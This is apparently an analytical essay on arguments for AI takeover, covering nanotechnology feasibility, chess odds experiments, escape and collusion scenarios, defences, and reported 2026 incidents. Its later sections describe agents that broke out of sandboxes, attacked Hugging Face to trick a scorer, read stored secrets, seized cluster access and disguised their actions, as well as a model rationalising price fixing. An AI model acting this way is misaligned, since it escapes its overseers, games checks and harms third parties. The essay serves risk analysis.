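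These experiments continue the work that titotal had called "fairly dead", though he allowed that someone might revive it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. The results weaken any forecast that assumes no progress in the field, but they are still far from a factory that copies itself. The team worked on silicon rather than diamond, in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, and placed one pair of atoms at a time.

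### The replies

Defenders of the pathway cite AlphaFold 2 as a warning against underestimating this kind of progress. One reply to *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* adds that a superintelligence has an easier task than AlphaFold's, because it can choose to build with the few proteins whose folding is especially predictable and needn't predict the shape of every natural protein.

The AlphaFold precedent is a good argument against confident claims that a calculation is impossible. It is weaker evidence that an AI could manage without experiments, because AlphaFold learned from a database of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. No comparable database exists for the machinery in the later steps of the pathway. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold 2 still made errors, especially in long flexible loops, and that small errors add up when a design has to work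 the first time.

Later versions of AlphaFold also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, and researchers use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The first step of Yudkowsky's pathway, designing a protein with a particular shape, would therefore be much easier for an AI today than he could assume in 2008. The AI would still have to find proteins that work together as a machine, and get that machine to build something tougher than protein.

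AI's general progress in research has a similar effect. In 2023, titotal wrote that AI mostly helped his work by speeding up some coding and paperwork. That is out of date if, as Cotra believes, AIs can almost do AI research on their own. But AI research happens largely on computers, where a program can run an experiment and read the result itself. Progress there makes it more likely that an AI could produce good designs, but it is weaker evidence about how many of them the AI would have to test in a laboratory.

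Drexler gives a reason to think that few tests might be needed. In a passage from *Radical Abundance* quoted by one commenter, he observes that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by leaving wide margins for what they didn't know. An AI could do the same by choosing stiff, simple designs that work even if its calculations are slightly wrong, and by including several mechanisms for the same job. But Drexler also says that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel from first principles. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. His argument shows that a designer can do a lot with limited data, provided that somebody has already tested the materials.

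Biology is the strongest evidence that molecular machines are possible, as Yudkowsky and Soares's example of algae illustrates. Even titotal is more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria could exist. But *grey goo is unlikely* lists physical reasons to doubt that tiny machines could greatly outdo living cells. For example, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a nanobot made of rare materials would also have trouble finding them.

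Biology also helps the AI more with killing people than with replacing them. A modified virus might kill people, but it can't do their work, such as running power stations. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that the AI could use cells as a workforce only if it found a way to make them communicate and run software, which would take a lot of research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied differently in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not develop the technology soon, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He reasoned that a galaxy full of them surely could in a million years, if it is possible at all. Nobody knows how much less would be enough, so he spread his guesses over many orders of magnitude, noting that a million superintelligences could do vastly more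 research than humanity has done so far. He gave roughly a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. He acknowledged that the 50% was a guess, and thought titotal's numbers were too.

This seems reasonable as a claim about what advanced AI could eventually build, but it doesn't support the first premise. When titotal objected that experiments would hold the AIs back, Kokotajlo answered that they could have people do the physical work and might build an automated laboratory in a year or so. But he was imagining a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", and he agreed that the work would probably be much harder in secret. An AI with one computer and an email account would have to do the same research covertly, with far fewer minds and laboratories.

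The remaining reply is that nanotechnology is only one option, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008. An AI with enough options could still win if many of them failed. How much this reply helps the argument depends on how the options are related.

### The arithmetic of a plan with many steps

titotal remarks that a single unworkable step is enough to ruin the whole nanotechnology plan. Suppose that a plan has five steps, and that the AI has an 80% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, it completes all five with probability

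0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A five-step plan fails about two times out of three if each step has an 80% chance of working. If the AI has two independent routes through each step, each with an 80% chance of working, both fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The chance of getting through each step rises to 96%, and the chance of getting through all five rises to 82%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why sensible people can reach opposite conclusions about the same story. Someone who considers only the written steps will estimate something like the 33%, while someone who treats each step as an example, with alternatives behind it, will estimate something like the 82%. The relative gap is wider for longer plans. With twenty steps, the plan succeeds about 1% of the time if each step has one route, 44% if each has two and 85% if each has three.

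The 82% depends on the two routes failing for unrelated reasons. If a shared cause blocks both routes 10% of the time, and each route's own problems bring its total failure rate to 20%, the second route helps much less.

| Routes at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 80% | 33% |
| Two routes, no shared causes of failure | 96% | 82% |
| Two routes, half of each route's failures shared | 89% | 55% |
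| Two routes, all failures shared | 80% | 33% |

In these stories, a single problem can often defeat several of the AI's plans. If the AI has misunderstood how molecules behave on surfaces, all of its designs that rely on surfaces may fail together. If laboratories start checking their customers' identities, having a list of ten laboratories doesn't help. And if someone notices the AI and turns off its computer, every plan ends at once. An AI with one computer, one helper and one source of money is especially exposed, because all of its plans depend on them. Independent plans are also an asset, and an AI that starts with almost nothing has few of them until it has copied itself elsewhere.

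Dependence between the *steps* can work in the AI's favour. People might put its chance of passing each step at 80% because they are unsure whether it is intelligent enough for any of them. If it is, it passes all five, and if not, it fails at the start. Its chance of completing the plan is then 80%, even with one route per step. Multiplying the chances for each step therefore gives too low a figure when the doubts about each step are all the same doubt about the AI's ability. Multiplying is more appropriate when the obstacles are separate, such as whether a courier loses the parcel and whether the helper follows instructions.

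In the Ottawa experiments, Cowie and colleagues built two four-carbon chains side by side in four steps and counted how often each step worked. This is a real sequence of steps to compare with the invented one.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
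| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. That is impressive for a structure of eight carbon atoms, but a self-copying factory would need vastly more atoms.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes work on bare silicon, where each attempt gave the intended result only about 40% to 60% of the time. The team could aim for a particular arrangement over about five steps at most, since at 50% per step, five steps in a row succeed only 3% of the time. They then redesigned the tool for one reaction, the removal of silicon atoms. They shortened its legs and replaced a germanium atom with carbon, because calculations suggested the carbon bond would hold better. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, and the team went on to remove about ten in a row.

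Both sides of the nanotechnology dispute can find support in this. A calculation pointed to the change that fixed an unreliable step, and a superintelligence should be good at such calculations. But Blue and colleagues learned what needed fixing by watching hundreds of attempts, and they needed more attempts to test the fix. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, a process with a hundred such steps would succeed only 13% of the time.

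Living cells get round this problem by checking and repairing their work, and a nanofactory would have to as well. The Ottawa team has a simple version, in which the tool picks up a stray silicon atom left behind by an earlier step. An AI could also repeat any failed step of its larger plan, as long as the failure did no lasting damage and nobody noticed it. Each retry helps in the same way as another route, but takes time and increases the risk of discovery. Patience and secrecy can therefore partly make up for unreliable steps, but they would slow the takeover, and its speed is what makes the stories so alarming.

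### How much material skill can replace

These disputes raise the more general question of how much ability can make up for a lack of assets. Chess players can measure this in their game, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some pieces. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's fight against an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that working out the details was pointless, since the amateur would lose anyway. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested what would happen if the amateur had more pieces than the grandmaster.

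On the Elo scale of chess strength, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100. He played Stockfish 14, a chess program rated at about 3549, well above the best human player. Based on these ratings, he had less than one chance in a million in an ordinary game. He removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the highest strength available on the website Lichess.

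| Stockfish starts without | titotal's win rate | Nominal value of the missing pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | About 90% | 9 points |
| Two bishops | About 50% | 6 points |
| A rook | About 2% | 5 points |

He also tried a few games with Stockfish missing only a knight, and lost them all. The samples are small. He played ten games at queen odds and mentions only four with two bishops missing. He needed about twenty games at rook odds to get a draw and another thirty to get a win.

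With an extra queen, he tried to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. Each exchange made his lead proportionally larger and left Stockfish with fewer ways to trick him. An extra rook was much less useful, although it is nominally worth only a point less than two bishops. A rook starts in a corner and usually matters late in the game, so he spent the opening playing Stockfish on roughly equal terms and had often lost his advantage by the time the rook could help. Armies and police forces might be like that rook if an AI could do most of its work before anyone called on them.

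titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome. He doesn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AGI. He also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says that the same handicap is worth more to a better player. A missing knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, and perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. People benefit from extra resources only if they know how to use them.

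Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for measuring the limits of skill because it assumes perfect replies, so in a losing position it doesn't try to set traps that only a human would fall into. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions for playing at odds that assume a strong but fallible opponent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, rated around 2100 in fast games on Lichess, beat a later version of Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt. The same player then lost badly to Leela, which was playing without its queen.

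Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test. In November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against club players and masters with an average rating of 2166, who could win prize money. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela played at the pace of a fast game on a home computer, with up to twelve games running at once. Every human who won played at 97% accuracy or better, as measured by Stockfish. In much faster games, also without a rook, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty.

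The largest change is at queen odds, where titotal had won easily. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that in fast games a person now needs a rating of roughly 2400, close to international master level, to break even. At rook odds, playing slow games instead was worth about 600 rating points to humans. If the same holds at queen odds, the break-even rating in a slow game would be about 1800, still far above titotal's 1100. His experiment showed that extra material can beat superhuman skill, but it greatly underestimated how much material that takes when the stronger side has learned to exploit human weaknesses.

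titotal acknowledges that the real world favours the AI more than chess does in several ways. It allows secrets, betrayal and new technology, which tend to help the more intelligent side. Chess players know from the first move that they have an opponent, but a commenter pointed out that an AI would have no reason to reveal itself while it was weak, so people might not use their advantages until it was too late. titotal was thinking mainly of an AI that people discover early, while it still relies on them for electricity and they can fire a missile at its servers.

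In other ways, chess makes things easier for the program. It knows all the rules and can work out exactly what any move would do to the board, so it never has to run an experiment. The nanotechnology dispute is largely about whether an AI could predict chemistry anywhere near as well. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers adjusted them along the way. An AI attempting to take over the world wouldn't get that much practice against humanity first.

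The handicap in a minimal-asset story is also much larger than any in these games. A chess program without its queen still has 30 points of material against 39. An AI with one computer and an internet connection is closer to a player with only a king, who can't win however well they play. The AI would have to persuade some of its opponents to work for it, which is impossible in chess, though outside it people with enough charm or money often succeed.

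## Second premise: more resources never hurt the AI's chances

The usual argument for monotonicity is short. An AI with money can leave it in the bank, and an AI with robots can leave them in the warehouse. It can still follow any plan it could have followed without them, and it may now have a better one. If the AI always picks the best plan open to it, then

P(win) = the highest chance of success among all the plans open to the AI

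and adding plans to a list can't lower the highest number on it.

This reasoning assumes that the new asset doesn't affect the old plans' chances of success. Suppose a jeweller offers a job to a man who is planning to rob the shop. The man would get a key and the alarm code, but he could ignore both and climb in through the skylight as planned. However, the jeweller would now have his name, address and photograph, so the skylight plan would be riskier than before. The man can avoid this by turning the job down. An AI mostly can't, because it starts wherever its developers put it, which is on computers they supervise.

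Whether monotonicity is true therefore depends largely on what "other things equal" means. If it means that the AI gets an asset and nothing else changes, monotonicity is almost certainly true, but AIs rarely get assets that way. People use the a fortiori argument to reach conclusions about real AIs, whose assets have owners, so monotonicity has to hold for the asset and its burdens together.

### Supervision and permission

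An AI that holds something by permission can lose it very quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a government order, received on 12 June 2026, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, although it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so the model lost its users because of something a person had done with it. Global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

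Access that others can revoke is worth less to an AI than something it controls outright, but that doesn't make it harmful. An AI with hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal before anyone cut off its access to them. If it then lost them all, it would usually be no worse off than an AI that never had any. The exception is an AI that depends on one owner for everything, including the computers it runs on, because that owner could shut it down. In a story where the AI starts with almost nothing, someone could also switch off its computer, but they would first have to identify it.

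Supervision is a more serious burden, because it can spoil plans that don't use the asset at all. Anthropic also describes monitoring meant to catch successful attacks on Fable 5's safeguards, and a rule that customers' data is kept for 30 days. These precautions target people who misuse the model, but a stored conversation would normally include the model's replies, so an AI that plotted through its customers would leave evidence.

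An AI inside a company could shed these burdens by sending a copy of itself somewhere else. If nobody noticed, the copy would be roughly where the AI in a minimal-asset story begins. This gives a lower bound that doesn't rely on monotonicity:

P(win with resources) ≥ P(unnoticed escape) × P(win from nothing after such an escape)

If a reader puts the chance of an unnoticed escape at 50% and the chance of then winning from nothing at 5%, the floor is 2.5%. With 90% and 95%, the floor is about 86%. The two high estimates fit together, since an AI that could take over the world from a single computer could presumably also get a copy of itself past its developers. Supervision therefore does little to protect people from the AI in Yudkowsky's stories. It could do much more against a weaker AI, such as the level-6 AI in the example with three thresholds, but a minimal-asset story sets no floor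 for that AI.

### Alice and Alpha

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) examine an escape like this. A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create an AGI called Alice, and Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In the simplest version, the escaped copy wins because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to keep an AI safe and obedient. Xu and Shulman doubt this, because Alpha would start with between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the copy.

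They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They write that the employee would need 13 years to catch up, even if the employee's money grew twice as fast as the fund's. That figure is right only if the ratio of the fund's money to the employee's halves every year. As a commenter pointed out, catching up would take far longer at ordinary rates of return. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, it would take almost 200 years.

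But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which Xu and Shulman think could be worth closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%. Alice similarly leaves with its own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It could sell them to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would get 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights would be worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to Beta, but their assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion. Another commenter thought competition would cut profits by much more than half, since each seller could keep undercutting the other.

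Even $50 billion would be a lot of money for an AI that supposedly starts with nothing. It would have to find a buyer willing to run a rogue AI, and it could hardly sue if the buyer didn't pay. Still, comparing only their bank balances would overstate the gap between the escaped Alice and Alpha.

The two copies of Alice are a good test of monotonicity because they are equally capable, live in the same world, and differ only in their resources and constraints.

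| | Copy inside Alpha | Escaped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Alpha's data centres | Whatever it can rent or steal |
| Money | Alpha's, as far as Alpha lets it spend | Whatever it can earn, steal or get for its weights |
| Supervision | Alpha can watch, test and retrain it | None until somebody finds it |
| Law | Must keep to Alpha's legal and ethical limits | Can break the law, but can't rely on its protection |
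| If people learn what it is doing | Alpha can switch it off | People have to find every copy, and governments may use force |

In the comments on Xu and Shulman's post, Donald Hobson objects to treating resources as something each side simply has, because an AI can steal or sabotage them, or trick their owner into using them for its purposes. Kokotajlo agrees, and adds that the copy inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. If no amount of money could make that copy work fully for Alpha, he thinks the escaped copy would probably win however rich Alpha was. He also cites three conquistadors, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, as evidence that a few people can defeat a great many. Their victories show that counting resources is a poor way to predict a winner, but they had weapons, ships and local allies, which an AI on a rented server would lack.

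Unlike the hedge fund's employee, Alice can both leave and stay, with one copy avoiding Alpha's rules while another uses Alpha's computers. This supports monotonicity, because the escaped copy keeps its freedom and gains an ally with a data centre. But the copy that stays could also be a liability. If Alpha discovers the escape, it can question and test this exact duplicate thousands of times to learn what the escaped copy is likely to do.

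### When the world changes too

Both copies of Alice face the same police, rival companies and computer security, but the a fortiori argument usually compares AIs in different worlds. Yudkowsky put a superintelligence into the world of 2008 and then into that of 2022, but a real one will arrive in a world that earlier AIs have changed.

To see why this matters, suppose that better defences raise two of the thresholds from the earlier example.

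| World | Capability needed to win from nothing | Capability needed with a company's computers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the story | 9 | 6 |
| Somewhat better defences | 11 | 8 |
| Much better defences | 13 | 10 |

Resources help the AI in every row, so monotonicity holds in each world. Yet a level-9 AI would win from nothing in the first world and lose even with a company's computers in the third. By contrast, a world full of robots and automated laboratories might lower both thresholds, because it would give an AI more to hire or take over.

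Xu and Shulman quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on why the world will probably change before an AI can take it over. He reasons that if someone can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it. The owners of the earlier system would have had six months of enormous profits, and perhaps a military advantage. In his 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano made a similar point about nanotechnology. He expects that before any AI can use it to overpower humanity, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. Only the second possibility is reassuring, so he is objecting mainly to the story and much less to the claim that AI is dangerous.

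Matthew Barnett, who also studies the future of AI, is more optimistic. He expects nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread widely, so people can see attacks coming and prepare. By the time an AI can build nanobots as good as living cells, he thinks, people may even be able to upload their minds to computers, where no biological virus could infect them. His general point doesn't depend on this example, which is at least as speculative as the nanobots, but it does assume gradual progress. One reply is that nobody has a theory of how much capability a given investment will produce, so a single AI could pull far ahead before anyone had adapted.

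Drexler thinks defenders could do better by moving first than by adapting. He argues that people could use AIs for limited tasks, such as designing equipment or looking for holes in a defence, without building one that pursues goals of its own. With the help of these AIs, defenders could prepare on a huge scale while they still controlled nearly all the world's resources, and keep those resources away from any hostile AI that came later. If this worked, giving more resources to AIs in general would *lower* the chance that any particular AI could take over. Drexler's plan is compatible with monotonicity, because monotonicity is a claim about the resources one AI has.

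Drexler's critics doubt that anyone could build enough of these limited systems before less careful researchers built a more general one. Yudkowsky asks how people would use the weaker AIs to stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later.

### How much the defences could do

At the end of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo et al. (2025), an AI that already controls factories and robots releases a dozen biological weapons and kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

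Vitalik estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a further factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a further 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks a cut in that range would stop even measles, but that is true only towards the top of it. By the usual estimate, someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. A tenfold cut would leave more than one new case for each old one, so the disease would keep spreading. An engineered virus could be even harder to contain, although he expects the defences to improve well beyond these figures.

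Vitalik hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking, though he doesn't promise that people would win if it did. An AI with nothing might be harder to deter, since it has less to lose. But the premise concerns only AIs that do attack. If his defences could stop an AI that controls factories and robots, they should also stop an equally capable AI with one computer in the same world.

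Computer security offers a small real-world test of whether defenders can get ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

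The *number* of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. The model seems to have helped the firms find flaws that attackers hadn't reached, without reducing the attacks that did occur. Mosk also found that outside researchers reported fewer flaws in the protected firms' software and more in other firms' software. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in August Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that AI had shifted the balance towards attackers. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the warning. But the differences between firms may also partly explain it, since some firms can have a head start while the danger grows for the rest.

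### Whose side the other AIs are on

The defenders in these examples used AI that did what they wanted. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the scenario's bad ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agrees that a trustworthy rival AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but thinks it would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would feel more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

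In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He may be right about an AI that needs factories and armies, since its opponents would have time to catch up. But if an AI can win with one laboratory and a self-copying machine, six months could be far too long.

Abram Demski raises a different problem. In *AI 2027*, the best AIs are all allied with one another, and people would have to rely on them to develop the defences. The AIs could fail to produce a defence that would stop them, or produce a poor one. Davidson suggests that a company could ask both its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI left out a good idea the experts had found. Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on what the omission meant,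 since even an honest AI might rank the ideas differently. The check would also miss any defence that only a superintelligence could think of.

Yudkowsky doubts that people build defences ahead of time. In the same discussion, he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic deliberately gave defenders early access to the model. But those defenders were firms protecting their own software against familiar kinds of attack, and the benefit to them was obvious.

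Having more AIs also wouldn't protect people if the AIs worked together. Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences, whose goals conflict with people's, could probably coordinate against humanity and share the gains. Another commenter wonders whether people could offer one of the AIs a better deal. With three AIs, each might expect a third of the future, so people could offer one of them 80% to fight the other two. A third commenter replies that people couldn't enforce the deal once the AI no longer needed them, and Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer so much.

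Drexler has argued that developers can design systems of AIs in which collusion is difficult. They could use many AIs with different training and conflicting tasks, limit how the AIs communicate, and make it possible for a single defector to expose a plot. He claims only that some such systems would work, which is much easier to defend than the claim that AIs will never collude. But companies would have to choose to build these systems, and Demski points out that companies tend to train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Even hundreds of companies might therefore end up with very similar AIs.

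Other AIs' computers, laboratories and robots would help a takeover if those AIs joined it, but hinder it if those AIs worked for people. You can't tell which will happen by counting what one AI owns. The premise that more resources never hurt an AI's chances is fairly safe for a given AI in a given world, provided that the AI can escape the burdens that come with its assets. Arguing from Yudkowsky's story to an AI in a company ten years from now also requires showing that new defences won't outweigh the AI's extra resources, and the story contains no evidence about that.

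## Third premise: real AI systems start with more

The AI in Yudkowsky's stories starts with a computer, a way to reach the outside world and whatever help it can talk strangers into giving. The third premise is that real AIs of the same capability will start with more. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the evidence comes from what people already give weaker systems.

### What AI systems have in late 2026

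Many of today's AI systems work as agents, which carry out long series of actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. They often have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training and testing agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers where they can run programs and edit files. OpenAI disabled internet access for some of these tasks, which implies that other tasks allowed it. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions there.

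Many people also use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August, 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, which falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures. But these surveys give little information about what the AI is allowed to do, because they count someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter the same as an engineer who lets an agent rewrite a company's software.

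A company can also run many copies of an AI at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ten thousand agents working for ten hours each do more than eleven years of round-the-clock work in total. The copies repeat each other's work and each knows only what it has found out itself, so this isn't equivalent to one mind thinking for eleven years. Still, the AI in a minimal-asset story would have to steal or rent a lot of hardware to get as much work done.

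Some of this work goes into building the next AI. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output in the second quarter of 2026, and in a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa tries to work out what this means for research. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the new code isn't worth much. Kwa thinks it plausible that AI has more than doubled the researchers' productivity, but some of his colleagues disagree. He lists several ways he could be wrong. For instance, AI may write longer programs to do the same job, or researchers may produce code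 for fun that doesn't help their research.

The speed at which the models improve is a more direct measure. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, so the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate of the overall pace falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a similar overall range of about 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't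 check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Real systems' role in research is probably their largest advantage over the AI in Yudkowsky's stories. An AI that helps to train its successor can influence a more capable system before that system exists, and its developer pays for the computers. But an AI can speed up research without directing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

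The evidence about money is weaker. People can spend a lot on the computing power that agents use. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models while investigating the July tests. But those credits paid to run the models and didn't give them money to spend as they chose. Developers do seem to expect AI to make commercial decisions, since they test how it makes them. In one such test, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical.

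### The assurance about the internet

Twenty years ago, all this access would have surprised many people who discussed AI risk. In a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall people assuring them that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. They cite this as a reason not to expect AI companies to become more careful later.

They don't name anyone who gave this assurance. The closest example from the time is Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, in which one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware. The speaker was suggesting a plan, not predicting what companies would do, and Yudkowsky was presenting a view he wanted to refute. Still, the dialogue shows that isolation was a familiar answer to the danger. Companies have since mostly set it aside in their products.

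Someone who gave the assurance could reply that they meant a superintelligence, which today's models aren't. This is fair, but nobody had to decide whether to connect a superintelligence. Companies connected models that seemed harmless, customers came to rely on the connection, and each new model was only somewhat more capable than the last. By the time a model is dangerous enough to isolate, isolating it may mean taking away something millions of people use every day.

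Companies can still keep their strongest models offline while they test them, and OpenAI has tightened its restrictions since July. The third premise is therefore less certain about internet access than about computing power, because developers can't train or run a very capable AI without giving it a great deal of hardware.

### Using an asset and controlling it

An AI *uses* an asset under supervision if people can watch what it does and take the asset away. An AI *controls* an asset if it can keep using it against their wishes. Today's systems use far more assets than the AI in a minimal-asset story starts with, but they control very little.

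| Asset | What AI systems may use | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | A connection, for many tasks | Whether to connect the system |
| Computing power | Data centres | The hardware and its electricity |
| Copies | Thousands at a time | When to start and stop them, and who holds the model's weights |
| Code | Tools for writing and running it | Whether to keep and deploy it |
| AI research | A large part of the work | What to train next, and whether to continue |
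| Money | Computing time that others pay for | The bank accounts |

The difference matters most when somebody wants to shut the system down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It mainly assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission or knowledge. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it withstand a determined effort to shut it down. Models have improved since then, so the conclusion may no longer hold for the strongest.

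People can use their control only if they know that something is wrong, and they increasingly rely on AI to detect it. When Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work for signs of unauthorised internet access, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. METR had to hand much of its analysis of the July tests to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The disguises were small and meant to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators were reading the same records.

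### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July tests measured how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, a program to attack, a service for installing other programs and, often, a very long time to think. It relaxed the safeguards it applies to its public products. It did not give the agents internet access and intended them to work alone.

OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack was unnecessary because they already had answers that the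 real scorer would have accepted.

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which briefly gave them unauthorized control of some of the company's computers.

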